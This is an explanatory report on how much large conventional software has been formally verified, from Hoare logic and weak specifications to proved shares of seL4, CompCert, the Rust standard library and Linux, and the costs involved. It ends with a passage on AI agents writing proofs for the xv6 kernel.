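# How much of large conventional software is formally verified, how well engineers understand it, and how it compares with learned systems

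## What a formal proof about a program establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, usually with a proof that a computer checks. The proof covers every input and state within its scope, rather than a sample of runs. A program's specification is the precise statement of what it must do or must never do. In the software industry, however, "verification" mostly means testing, according to *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, a survey by Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) of verified programs in use.

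In a 1949 talk in Cambridge, Alan Turing proposed that programmers show a routine is right by attaching assertions to it that someone could check one at a time. Robert Floyd made this into a formal method for flowcharts in 1967, and Tony Hoare adapted it to ordinary program text in 1969. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) recounts this history. In its modern form, Hoare's notation {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before the program S starts, Q is true when S finishes. The precondition P, which the caller must ensure, and the postcondition Q, which the program must then satisfy, form a contract. For a square-root function, the precondition might be that x is not negative, and the postcondition that the result is not negative and its square is within some small distance of x. If a caller passes −4, the contract guarantees nothing about the result.

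Every proof also assumes that the specification matches what people wanted, that the compiler translates the program faithfully, that the hardware behaves like its mathematical model, and that the proof checker is sound. These assumptions make up the trusted base. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions for the seL4 operating-system kernel, including those about some hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware, and says that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

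### A worked example

The function max takes two 32-bit integers, a and b, and returns the larger. If a > b, it returns a; otherwise it returns b. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a machine testing a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years to try them all. A proof covers them all with two cases. If a > b, the function returns a, which is at least a and at least b. If not, it returns b, which is at least b, and also at least a because a is not greater. Edsger Dijkstra described this difference when he remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence.

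A formal proof shows only that a program meets its specification. *Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin* (Blanchard, 2020), a tutorial for a tool that proves C programs, specifies that the function max must return a result that is at least a and at least b. The tool proves that the code meets this specification. Blanchard then replaces the function's body with a single instruction that always returns 2,147,483,647, and the tool correctly proves that version too, because no signed 32-bit integer is larger.

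This causes trouble in code that uses the function. A program that calls max(42, 37) and asserts that the answer is 42 fails to verify, because the tool checks the call using only the contract of max and ignores its body. For those inputs the contract allows every integer from 42 to 2,147,483,647. Adding a second clause, that the result equals a or b, leaves only 42, so the constant program now fails and the calling code passes. The second clause is not enough by itself, since a function that returned the smaller number would satisfy it. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives the same example for lists, where a program that returns the smallest element satisfies "the result is in the list".

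*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if its postcondition allows exactly one output for each input that the precondition permits, and weak if it allows more than one for some permitted input. The paper examines a benchmark of small programs in Dafny, a language with built-in contracts. A language model had written the specifications, under instructions to make some strong and others weak. Among files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were actually weak. For each of these, the paper supplies a second program that verifies against the same specification but gives a different answer on some input. One original method counts the rungs that someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only that the count not be negative. The method returns 462 on one input, yet a replacement that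 always returns 0 also verifies.

The figure comes from benchmark exercises, so it doesn't estimate how often specifications of production software are weak. But weak specifications also occur outside exercises. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (2012) describes a routine that merges two linked lists in a standard library of the Eiffel language. Its postcondition specified the merged list's length and the cursor's position but not the list's contents, and could not expose a bug in the routine. Language models make subtler mistakes of the same kind. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to require that two numbers have no common factor, but it required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6.

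Preconditions can also cause problems. The absolute value of −2,147,483,648 does not fit in a 32-bit integer, so Blanchard adds a precondition that excludes that input. The tool can then verify the function, but every caller must avoid the excluded input. If a precondition contradicts itself, for instance by requiring `a` to be both below and above zero, the tool will prove any postcondition, because no input satisfies the precondition and so there is no case in which the postcondition could fail.

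Blanchard sorts bugs into those that break the rules of the programming language, those that break the specification, and those where the specification differs from what its author intended. Proof can remove the first two kinds. Even a strong specification does not prevent the third, because it may describe the wrong behaviour precisely.

### Weak and strong properties

Much useful verification aims to prove properties that deliberately leave much of a program's behavior unspecified. These properties form a rough scale. The table's example of a safety rule comes from a pair of traffic lights at either end of a single-lane stretch of roadworks.

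| Property | What a proof excludes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | Stopping on an error such as division by zero | Wrong answers |
| Memory safety | Reading or writing memory that the program should not touch | Wrong answers, or a stop with an error message |
| Selected safety rules | Breaking a particular rule, such as "never green at both ends" | Anything the rules leave out, such as red at both ends for ever |
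| Functional correctness | Any departure from a specification of everything the program should do | Harm from a mistaken specification, or from matters outside it |

The lower levels overlap more than the table shows. A C program can write past the end of an array without crashing, and a memory-safe program can still crash. A proof of a higher-level property also doesn't always establish the lower ones. The functional correctness proof of seL4 does rule out buffer overflows and similar errors. But Frama-C proved that Blanchard's absolute-value function satisfied its postcondition while the function still contained an integer overflow, because the user has to switch on the check for run-time errors.

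AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* is a guide to SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. It recommends proving the absence of run-time errors as the default target for critical software, and proving key safety or security properties for a subset of the code. It describes full functional proof as rare and usually confined to small parts of an application.

Some properties, such as progress, fall outside functional correctness as people usually state it and need separate proofs. Hoare's original example was a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. It sets r to x and q to 0, then, as long as y ≤ r, subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proved that when the program finishes, x = r + y·q and r < y, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. The theorem has no precondition on y. When y is 0, the loop runs forever, but the theorem is still true because it covers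 only runs that finish. Turing had already described a way to prove that a program finishes in 1949, by finding a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot do so indefinitely. Here r is such a quantity, provided y is greater than 0. The traffic lights that stay red forever also fail to make progress, though they never break their safety rule.

A program proved functionally correct may still answer too late or let one user learn another's secrets. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article on the use of seL4 in an autonomous helicopter, reports a confidentiality proof and an analysis of worst-case running time as separate work done after the proof of functional correctness. The confidentiality proof does not cover what an observer could infer from how long operations take.

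### The main methods

Deductive proof follows Hoare's approach. The engineer annotates the program with contracts, and rules of inference break the claim into small logical steps. For example, one rule joins two steps by inferring {P} A; B {R} from {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}. In the division program, the step r := x makes x = r + y·0 true, and the step q := 0 then makes x = r + y·q true, so together they establish x = r + y·q from any starting point. For the loop, the engineer has to find an invariant, a statement that each turn of the loop preserves, and x = r + y·q is one. When the program divides 17 by 5, the pair (r, q) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q is 17 each time. People still have to supply much of the reasoning, whether they use tools such as Frama-C and Dafny, which hand the resulting logical formulas to automatic solvers, or a proof assistant such as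 Isabelle, where a person guides the proof and the machine checks it.

Model checking replaces this reasoning with exhaustive search. The tool builds every reachable state of a simplified model of the program and checks whether any of them violates the property. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the model records only whether each integer is zero. If the simplification keeps every behaviour of the original and the search finds no violation, the original has none. A violation in the model may be spurious, however, because the model treats different numbers, such as 1 and 2, as the same. Bounded model checking instead limits the search by following each loop for at most N turns, with N often 2 or 3. With a bound of 3, a tool would cover the division of 17 by 5 but not of 20 by 5, which takes four turns. Finding no violation then establishes the property only up to the bound, unless the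 tool also shows that no run goes further.

Abstract interpretation runs the program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. To find out whether a divisor can be zero, the tool might track only signs. Positive plus positive gives positive, so if x is positive, dividing by x + x is safe. Positive minus positive could be anything, so the tool records "unknown". The method needs few annotations, but it reports any error it can't rule out, so some of its alarms are false. For example, x − x + 1 always equals 1, but an analysis of signs alone reports that it might be zero. A finer abstraction removes some of these false alarms but takes more computation.

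### What no tool can decide

No tool can decide the correctness of every program. If a tool could always tell whether a given program finishes on a given input, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program finishes when run on its own text. D then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D runs on its own text, the tool's answer is wrong either way, so the tool cannot exist. A tool that decided all questions of correctness would have to decide this one too, because "the program finishes" is a valid specification. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could search all their states, but a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number more than 2,400 digits long.

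The argument rules out a single method that works for every program, but it does not rule out a proof for any particular program. The proof for max needed two cases, and the proof for the division program needed one invariant and one decreasing quantity. Because no method works for every program, tools can return a third answer, "unknown". Huang and colleagues describe getting this answer or finding a fault as the most common daily experience of verification, after which the engineer adjusts the program, the specification or the proof and tries again. The cause of an "unknown" is often mundane, and AdaCore warns that automatic provers can miss provable properties, mostly those involving division, remainders or floating-point numbers.

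"Complete" verification can mean that a proof covers the whole system, or that a tool or set of rules can prove every true property. Coverage varies in practice. SPARK users can analyse an entire program or only the parts they mark, and far from all of the helicopter's software had a proof. *Structured Parallel Programming* (2018) notes that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Hoare-style rules cannot prove every true property. They can be complete relative to the logic beneath them, a notion due to Stephen Cook, which means that they can derive every true contract if given every truth about numbers. An incomplete tool can still prove the whole of a given system, as Frama-C did with max, so Gödel's and Turing's results do not show that proving an entire operating system is impossible.

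Conventional software means programs whose explicit source code determines their behaviour. Whether anyone has formally verified large programs of this kind, and how well engineers understand the unverified code, are questions of fact. The answers bear on the argument that ordinary software is no better verified or understood than learned systems, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights produced by training. Judging that argument requires knowing which property of a large program has been proved, for how much of the code and on what trusted base, and what its engineers know about the rest.

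## Counting how much existing code has been proved

A proved share is the fraction of a codebase that a proof covers. It depends on the unit of counting, the denominator and the property being proved, and changing any of these can change it a great deal. For example, the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code at its first complete proof in 2009, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. The proof covered 7,500 lines of C. It left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of C, mostly for starting the machine. For functional correctness, the proved share was therefore 86% of the C code (7,500/8,700) and 81% of the whole kernel (7,500/9,300). For confidentiality it was still zero, because that proof came later.

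The denominator also depends on what counts as "the system". seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only the work that needs full control of the hardware and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. If a manufacturer ships it in a product with a million lines of other software, the same 7,500 lines that make up 81% of the kernel are about 0.7% of the product's code.

Counting lines gives a long function more weight than a short one, while counting functions treats them alike. Another unit is the entry point, a function that outside code can call. Suppose a library has two entry points and eight internal functions that only those two use. A tool that follows every call from the entry points checks all ten functions, but it checks the internal eight only with the values that the entry points pass to them. The proved share is then 2 of 2 if we count entry points, but 2 of 10 if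 we count functions proved safe for every caller. If an engineer later calls an internal function from somewhere new, the proof doesn't cover that call.

The proved share of a single program can also depend on the property being proved. According to the extended version of Huang and colleagues' survey, every machine instruction in the experimental operating system Verve has a safety proof, except those in the boot loader. Only the lowest layer, the Nucleus, also has a proof of correctness, so Verve could accurately be described as almost entirely proved or as partly proved.

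### The record of deployed systems

Huang and colleagues have compiled probably the broadest record of proved software in use, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published the final version in 2026. They included a system if someone had mathematically proved that it had properties from its requirements, and if it was either publicly available or clearly in production with several users. They searched the literature and, because many industrial projects never appear in journals, also circulated a questionnaire from December 2020. Replies covered 20 systems, 10 of them relevant. By October 2021 they had 65 candidates, and 32 of these met the criteria. They could confirm that 21 of the 32 were still in use or under development.

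*Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, a "living review" by Huang, Ebersold and colleagues that is still collecting new cases, covers 32 systems. Eight are operating systems or hypervisors, which let one machine run several operating systems at once. Six are compilers, five are libraries and four come from aviation. The others include a driverless airport shuttle, a tunnel control system and a conference manager. All the systems come from Europe or the United States. Huang and colleagues name desktop applications, healthcare systems and machine-learning software among the missing areas, and warn that published accounts usually describe successes. The list shows what kinds of program people have proved, but it can't be used to calculate the proved share of all software, because the systems are not a sample of all software and the review has no total to compare them with.

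The survey gives a size for 28 of the 32 systems. The median is about 28,000 lines, and nine systems have 85,000 or more. The sizes add up to about 2.58 million lines, of which a single web browser, Quark, accounts for 38%. These are six of the survey's entries:

| System | What it does | Lines listed | Property listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compiles C programs | 135,000 | The compiled program keeps the meaning of the source |
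| seL4 | Operating-system kernel | More than 10,000 | Functional correctness, security |
| NATS iFACTS | Supports air-traffic controllers | 250,000 | No run-time errors, functional correctness, memory safety |
| Sizewell B | Shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency | 150,000 | Functional correctness |
| Hyper-V | Hypervisor | 105,000 | Functional correctness, safety |
| Quark | Web browser | 976,000 | Security |

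The third column includes code that has not been proved. In the extended version, Huang and colleagues break down Quark's 976,000 lines. WebKit, an existing engine that draws web pages and runs their scripts, makes up 969,109 of them. The proof covers a browser kernel of 859 lines, or about 0.09% of the total. The total also includes 4,383 lines of proof text.

Quark runs every component except its kernel in a sandbox, where the component can reach sensitive resources only through the kernel. The proof establishes that browser tabs cannot interfere with one another, and it protects cookies and the address bar. If the sandboxes work, 859 proved lines stop nearly a million unproved lines from breaking those rules, although WebKit can still crash or draw a page wrongly. Quark may not belong in a list of deployed systems. In the mailing-list post *Has formal verification actually been useful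 in the real world?*, Metzger (2017) described it as an experimental browser that nobody had deployed or maintained. It presumably meets the survey's definition of deployed because anyone can download it.

CoCon, a system for managing submissions to academic conferences, has a kernel with a proof of confidentiality. The proof does not cover the web interface, where a bug that made privacy violations possible was discovered during CoCon's second conference.

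The proof of Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, was unfinished. The extended survey reports that the team verified 30,000 of 100,000 lines of C and 4,500 of 5,000 lines of assembly code, or 33% overall. Microsoft Research's *VCC*, the project page for the verification tool, puts the size of Hyper-V at about 60,000 lines of C and assembly code together, in which case the same 34,500 lines would be 58%. The two counts may come from different versions or treat comments differently, so it is safest to say that the project proved somewhere between a third and three-fifths of the code.

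The size of the Sizewell B software, which controls when a pressurised-water reactor in Suffolk shuts down, is uncertain by a similar factor. Analysts compared every procedure that could run while the reactor was on line with a mathematical version of its specification, starting with procedures that call no others and working upwards. Huang and colleagues list 150,000 lines, but they also report that the analysts raised about 2,000 comments, one for every 30 lines, which implies about 60,000 lines. The larger figure may include code that never runs on line, but Huang and colleagues do not resolve the difference. With either figure, the analysis remains one of the largest cases of checking an existing program against its full specification.

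iFACTS raises a different problem. It predicts aircraft positions up to 18 minutes ahead, and British controllers have used it since November 2011. Its engineers wrote it in SPARK and concentrated on proving that it has no run-time errors such as overflow or division by zero. The tools turned this claim into 152,927 small logical statements and proved 151,026 of them, or 98.76%, automatically. It would be easy to quote that percentage as the proved share, but it measures how much of the proof needed no human help. Engineers analysed the rest by hand. (The survey gives the rest as 1,701 statements, though subtraction gives 1,901.) For run-time errors, the share of the 250,000 lines is close to 100%. The survey lists functional correctness as well, without a figure for how much of the code has contracts that express it. AdaCore's guidance describes full functional proof in SPARK as rare, so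 that share is probably much smaller.

Some line counts also include proofs. The 31,000 lines for HACL\*, a library of cryptographic routines, consist of 801 lines of specification, 22,926 lines of code and proof together, and 7,225 lines of C generated from them, which is the only part that runs on users' machines. CompCert's count also includes specifications and proofs, because its developers wrote the verified parts in Coq, a proof assistant that is also a programming language.

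CompCert's proof covers the passes that translate C to assembly code, but not the preprocessor, assembler or linker. Tests suggest that this boundary matters in practice. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares compilers on them, found 79 bugs in the GCC compiler and 202 in LLVM. In six years of processor time, it found none in the verified parts of CompCert. The proof doesn't cover the programs being compiled, so a faulty C program is still faulty after CompCert translates it.

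Replacing Quark's entry with 859 lines and Hyper-V's with 34,500 cuts the survey's total from 2.58 million lines to about 1.53 million. The lower total would still be a poor measure of proved code, because it counts some lines of proof as program code and combines code proved free of overflow with code proved functionally correct.

What the seL4 proofs cover has changed since 2009. The seL4 project now counts about 10,000 verified lines and has proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors. For some configurations, proofs also show that the machine code matches the C code, that the kernel enforces security, and that the system starts in the state its designer described. A configuration is a version of the kernel built for a particular processor with particular features, and any statement about seL4's coverage has to specify which configuration it describes. For example, versions that run on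 several processors at once do not have the same proof.

According to the project, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In the same period, people found defects in unverified configurations and small ones in the unverified start-up code and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The project has an interest in this comparison, but it does report the defects in its unverified parts. The code was not unusually clean to begin with. In its 2009 figures, Trustworthy Systems counted 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of which the proof work uncovered.

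### Code written for proof and code proved as it stood

The developers of most systems with a high share of proved code planned for proof from the start. *seL4*, the original research paper on the kernel, describes how its designers started from scratch and considered the proof in every major decision. They first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that makes side effects explicit, and the proof team imported it into their proof assistant. Both groups revised the prototype until they agreed, and then programmers rewrote it by hand in C for speed.

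They also removed features that make proofs difficult. The proof covered only a version for one processor, where two parts of the kernel never run at the same time. The kernel disables interrupts while it runs, except at a few chosen points where it checks whether one is waiting. Ordinary programs contain the device drivers, apart from a timer driver, and decide how to share out memory, so the proof has to show that the mechanism for allocating memory works, but not that any particular allocation is sensible. These decisions moved a lot of difficult code out of the kernel, so that code isn't part of the total when the proved share of the kernel is calculated.

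CompCert and HACL\* were new programs too. The engineers of iFACTS used formal methods throughout development and had to prove each change before adding it to the shared code. When a proved replacement for existing code is written, programmers may keep using the original. This happened with EiffelBase 2, a library of lists, tables and other basic structures. Its developers first tried to extend the contracts of the existing Eiffel library, but ended up writing a new implementation with a simpler structure and proving it functionally correct. Huang and colleagues report that most Eiffel programmers still use the old library because their existing code depends on it.

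At least four projects in the survey started from code that others had written without this kind of proof in mind. One was Sizewell B, where analysts checked the software after it was written, though some of their findings led to minor changes. On Hyper-V, the proof team could add annotations but could not change how the program ran. The code was heavily optimised for speed, mixed C with assembly, and ran many operations at the same time. The team still found several design and concurrency bugs that testing had missed.

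The third, PikeOS, is a commercial operating system for aircraft and other critical equipment. Its documentation was little help in writing contracts, so the proof team worked out what its programmers had intended from test cases, certification requirements and the source code. When a specification is inferred from the code, a mistake in the code can end up in the specification, and the proof will not reveal it. A count of proved lines does not show this weakness. PikeOS also kept changing during the proof. At first the team applied each update, which took time from the proof, but later they worked on a fixed version. Any figure for the share of code proved should therefore state the version as well as the property proved.

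The fourth was the control software of a Dutch road tunnel. Researchers modelled it separately from the company's own development and found a deadlock (a state in which the software waits forever) that unit tests and code review had not caught.

### The Rust standard library

The largest recent attempt to prove existing code targets the standard library of Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Programmers mark code as "unsafe" when it needs an operation the compiler cannot check, and they take responsibility for that code. If unsafe code breaks the language's rules, the program has undefined behaviour, meaning the language no longer guarantees what the program will do. The standard library provides strings, lists and other basics to nearly every Rust program, and much of it consists of unsafe code inside functions that are supposed to be safe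 for any caller.

In November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services launched a contest to prove that Rust's standard library has no undefined behaviour. The organisers divided the work into challenges with cash rewards. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) counts roughly 34,000 functions in the library. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026), the research paper on the project, describes it as the largest verification campaign reported for a software library, both by the number of functions proved free of some kinds of undefined behaviour and by the number of independent contributors.

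Most of the proofs use Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust. Kani needs a proof harness, a short function that calls the code being checked. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (2025) gives an example for a function called double, which takes a 32-bit signed integer. The harness leaves the input open, where an ordinary test would pick a number, and asserts that double returns "None" if the input is more than half of the largest such integer. Kani checks this assertion for every possible input, including about 1.07 billion for which the answer should be "None". The proof doesn't show that double(3) equals 6, because the harness doesn't assert it.

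For the first year, contributors wrote nearly all the harnesses by hand. They produced 725, of which 694 used contracts. By October 2025 the number of new contracts had levelled off, with only a small part of the library covered. Amazon's engineers then built Autoharness, which goes through the library and generates a harness for each function it can handle. A generated harness calls the function with every possible value of its inputs and relies on Kani's built-in checks. These look for reads and writes outside a block of memory, the use of null or dangling pointers (dangling pointers refer to memory the program has already given up), the use of uninitialised memory, and arithmetic overflow in unsafe code.

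Autoharness produced 16,748 harnesses and, according to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, skipped 17,207 functions. With one harness per function, the total is 33,955 functions, which agrees with the Foundation's round figure.

| Group of functions | Number | Share of 33,955 |
|---|---|---|
| Received a generated harness | 16,748 | 49% |
| Passed Kani's checks with a generated harness | 11,970 | 35% |
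| Met a full contract, with a generated or hand-written harness | 989 | 3% |
| Skipped by Autoharness | 17,207 | 51% |
| Skipped because they are generic | 9,635 | 28% |

Together, the 35% and the 3% cover between 35% and 38% of the library, because some of the 989 functions with contracts are also among the 11,970, while others have only hand-written harnesses. A pass under a generated harness means that Kani found none of the errors on its list, while a proof against a contract covers whatever that contract states. Many contracts in this project specify safety rather than correct results, so the 3% does not measure full functional correctness and is not directly comparable with seL4's 81%.

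The results for the 11,970 functions also vary in strength. About 10,200 are safe functions, which any Rust program may call with any values of the right type. Kani follows each call through all the functions it leads to, including unsafe ones, so a pass is good evidence that callers cannot trigger the listed errors. Counting these safe functions resembles counting entry points, because Kani checks the unsafe code they call only in the ways they use it.

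A pass can mean less for an unsafe function. For example, a function might label a run of bytes as valid text without checking them. It passes because labeling the bytes never accesses the wrong memory, whatever they contain. But another function may later rely on the label and go wrong if the bytes aren't valid text. A harness without a contract leaves out the precondition that the bytes must be valid. The Rust Foundation therefore uses some of these passes to decide what to examine next and does not count them as complete safety proofs.

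A failure is just as hard to interpret without a precondition. Of the 16,748 generated harnesses, 4,778 did not lead to a successful verification, but some of the functions involved may be correct. For example, an unsafe function that reads the item at a given position should fail when the harness supplies every possible position and no precondition limits it to positions that exist. Among functions that got a harness, 71% passed, but that figure leaves out the half of the library that Autoharness could not attempt.

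The biggest group of skipped functions is generic. A generic function works for many types of data. For example, one sorting function might handle numbers, names or dates. The Rust compiler makes a separate copy for each type that a program uses, and Kani has no finished function to check until that copy exists. A proof for the copy that sorts numbers does not cover the copy that sorts names. Autoharness skipped another 3,826 functions because Kani could not generate arbitrary values of the types they take, such as raw pointers and references. These are often the functions that handle memory most directly, so the skipped half of the library is probably not representative of the whole.

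Other tools can reach some of this code. Researchers used VeriFast, a deductive verifier, on the library's linked list, where nearly every operation changes pointers and allocates memory by hand. They proved 19 functions directly, and the soundness of 5 more followed from those proofs. The result holds for every caller that respects Rust's types and for lists of any length. These 24 functions are less than 0.1% of the library, so the linked-list proof adds very little to a count of functions compared with thousands of automatic checks on simpler code.

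As of October 2025, *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* listed completed contest challenges for the code that reinterprets one type as another and for the memory buffer beneath Rust's growable arrays. Nobody had made progress on the challenges for strings, iterators, slices or the shared pointers Rc and Arc, all of which Rust programs use heavily. In 2026 the Foundation still listed Arc and the atomic types, which let several threads share data, among the unsolved problems.

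The effort found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability, but it did uncover an incorrect result from one arithmetic operation, some functions without a necessary "unsafe" label, and several errors in comments and documentation. The Foundation regards this as support for the library's existing testing. That is reasonable for the code that passed, but any remaining vulnerability would most likely be in the parts that are hardest to prove. The programme for RustConf (2026), the language's annual conference, summarised the result as more than 11,000 functions "machine-proved free of key memory-safety violations". The qualifier "key" is needed because Kani checks for a list of errors rather than every kind of undefined behaviour.

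The library releases a new version every six weeks, so any percentage of proved code applies only to a particular version. The tools run as part of the project's automatic checks on code changes, which makes the proofs easier to keep up to date than they were for PikeOS.

### An estimate for the Linux kernel

Linux is the kernel of Android phones and most servers, and its developers did not design it for proof. A rough upper estimate of its proved share doesn't require examining every file. The source tree passed 40 million lines in early 2025, counting comments and blank lines. It has grown since, so dividing the number of proved lines by 40 million slightly overstates the share.

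The best-known proofs concern cryptography, the BPF system and a variant of KVM, the kernel's hypervisor. The cryptographic code includes a routine from the HACL\* library for agreeing on secret keys. The kernel uses only part of that library, but counting all 7,225 lines of its C code gives an upper estimate.

BPF lets users load small programs into a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Before the kernel accepts a program, it checks that the program will stay within its own memory and finish. This check is a form of abstract interpretation, and it sometimes rejects safe programs. In one example, a program writes between 0 and 800 bytes into an 800-byte buffer, then writes no more than fits in the remaining space. This is safe, but the check tracks the second write's starting position and length separately, each as "between 0 and 800", so it calculates that the write might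 reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

Researchers have proposed letting users supply a proof in such cases, which a small checker inside the kernel would examine. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) found 13 bugs in an earlier checker of about 5,000 lines, some of which could let an unsafe program be accepted on the basis of a forged proof. They wrote a replacement, also called Keel, and proved that it accepts only valid proofs, handles memory safely and finishes within a bounded time. Keel is a new program designed for proof, while the original BPF analysis remains unproved and is part of Keel's trusted base.

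The KVM variant, called SeKVM, is a research version in which a small core protects virtual machines from the rest of the hypervisor. The proof covers that core, of roughly 4,000 lines. Counting Keel and SeKVM as if every Linux machine ran them gives the following total:

| Component | Lines counted | Why the count is generous |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic code | 7,225 | Includes all of HACL\*'s C code |
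| BPF proof checker | 5,000 | Uses the size of the earlier checker and treats Keel as part of the standard kernel |
| KVM core | 4,000 | Treats a research variant as part of the standard kernel |
| Total | 16,225 | |

The 16,225 lines are about 0.04% of 40 million. This count leaves out other proofs, including some for the code that translates BPF programs into machine instructions, but even 100,000 proved lines would be only 0.25%. Reaching 1% would require proofs of 400,000 lines of Linux. Huang and colleagues list 350,000 lines for the software of the C130J transport aircraft, the largest entry in their survey after Quark.

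No machine uses the whole source tree, which includes drivers for thousands of devices, so we could instead count only the code in one machine's kernel. If that kernel contained 2 million lines, including all 16,225 proved lines, the proved share would be higher but still only 0.8%.

These estimates apply to strong properties such as functional correctness and full memory safety. Researchers have also used model checkers to test many Linux drivers against single rules, such as releasing every lock the driver takes. An exhaustive check proves only that the driver follows that rule, usually assuming a simplified model of the rest of the kernel. The share of drivers proved to follow a given rule could be far higher than 1%, and would have to be counted separately.

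## Judging what it costs to prove existing code

Until recently, the supply of expert labour limited how much code anyone could prove. The usual example is the kernel seL4, which people often say took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Gernot Heiser, whose research group built seL4, corrects both figures in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog microkerneldude. The proof of seL4 itself took 11 person-years. The figure of 20 also includes work on proof libraries that other projects can reuse, such as one about fixed-size machine words. Of the 200,000 lines of proof, people wrote 165,000 and software generated the rest.

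Eleven person-years for 8,500 lines is about 1.3 person-years per thousand lines. At that rate, the 40 million lines of the Linux source tree would take about 52,000 person-years. This estimate is crude and probably too low, because seL4's designers, unlike Linux's, kept the kernel small and left out features that make proofs difficult.

### What practitioners say stops them

Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who work with deductive proof and analysed 29 of the interviews. Most of the interviewees worked in universities or the public sector, although 27 of the conversations dealt with industrial projects. More than half help to develop the tools they use, so if anything the group should be favourable to verification. These are some of the obstacles they raised:

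| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| The work takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automatic tools run too slowly | 16 |
| Colleagues outside the field find the results hard to follow | 15 |
| The tools are immature | 13 |
| Finding the proof is hard | 12 |
| Proofs need maintenance as the code changes | 12 |
| The benefit may not justify the cost | 10 |

The interviews were open conversations, so a low count for a view doesn't mean that the other interviewees disagreed with it. One interviewee called verification "ridiculously expensive". Asked when it is worth doing, 22 of the 29 cited how critical the software is. This fits the record of deployed systems, which consists largely of kernels, compilers, and software for reactors and aircraft.

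Some of the obstacles are worse for existing code. Eleven interviewees said that verification is practical only when the requirements are well defined, but old code often has no written requirements beyond its tests and manuals. Nine had to change their code because the tool did not support a language feature, such as floating-point numbers or generic functions. Such changes are riskier in existing code, where each one could introduce a fault into a program that customers already rely on. Eight described problems combining proved and unproved code, because nothing ensures that unproved callers satisfy a proved function's precondition.

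Interviewees also disagreed that more automation is always better. Automatic solvers save work until they fail, and then the engineer has to guess whether the code is wrong, the specification is wrong or the solver just couldn't find a proof. Nine interviewees described such tools as black boxes. This helps explain why the number of hand-written contracts in the Rust standard library contest levelled off after a year, even though the contest was well funded and offered cash rewards.

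### Proofs that language models write

A language model that writes programs can make mistakes that nobody notices, but when it writes a machine-checked proof, the proof checker rejects any invalid attempt and the model can try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, and that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it closely once and then accept proofs that nobody has read.

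An early measurement came from a compiler for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. One stage of the compiler names intermediate results, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". Zoe Paraskevopoulou guided Claude, Anthropic's language model, in proving that this stage preserves the meaning of programs, but wrote none of the proof. The proof is about 6,000 lines long and took 94.5 hours, while human experts had needed several months for a 4,200-line proof of a closely related stage. Claude had that older proof as a template, so some of the time saved was due to the experts' earlier work.

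A proof checker does not check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells verification services, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easier to produce. Language models make errors when they write specifications, so the projects that follow are best judged first by their theorems and who chose them, and then by their size.

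### The xv6 kernel

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, not far from the size of seL4, but it includes a file system and runs on several processor cores at once. Its developers did not write it with proof in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved it with AI agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Apart from fixing the bugs they found, they made only a few minor changes, such as disabling unsafe code that helps students debug their coursework.

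The theorem is about the compiled kernel, a single file of 8,725 instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design. The proof therefore doesn't rely on the compiler, assembler or linker being correct, but it requires a very detailed model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from the official formal description of a RISC-V core and added their own model of shared memory, a disk controller, serial ports and power failures. In this model, eight cores run at the same time, and another core or a device can act between any two memory accesses, even partway through an instruction.

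Checking every order of events separately would be hopeless, since two cores that each take ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways. The proof instead uses concurrent separation logic, which tracks which core or device owns each piece of memory at a given moment. While a core owns some memory, no other can change it, so the proof can follow that core one instruction at a time as if it were alone. When the core releases a lock, it gives up ownership of the memory the lock protects. A general theorem then shows that these separate arguments hold for every interleaving.

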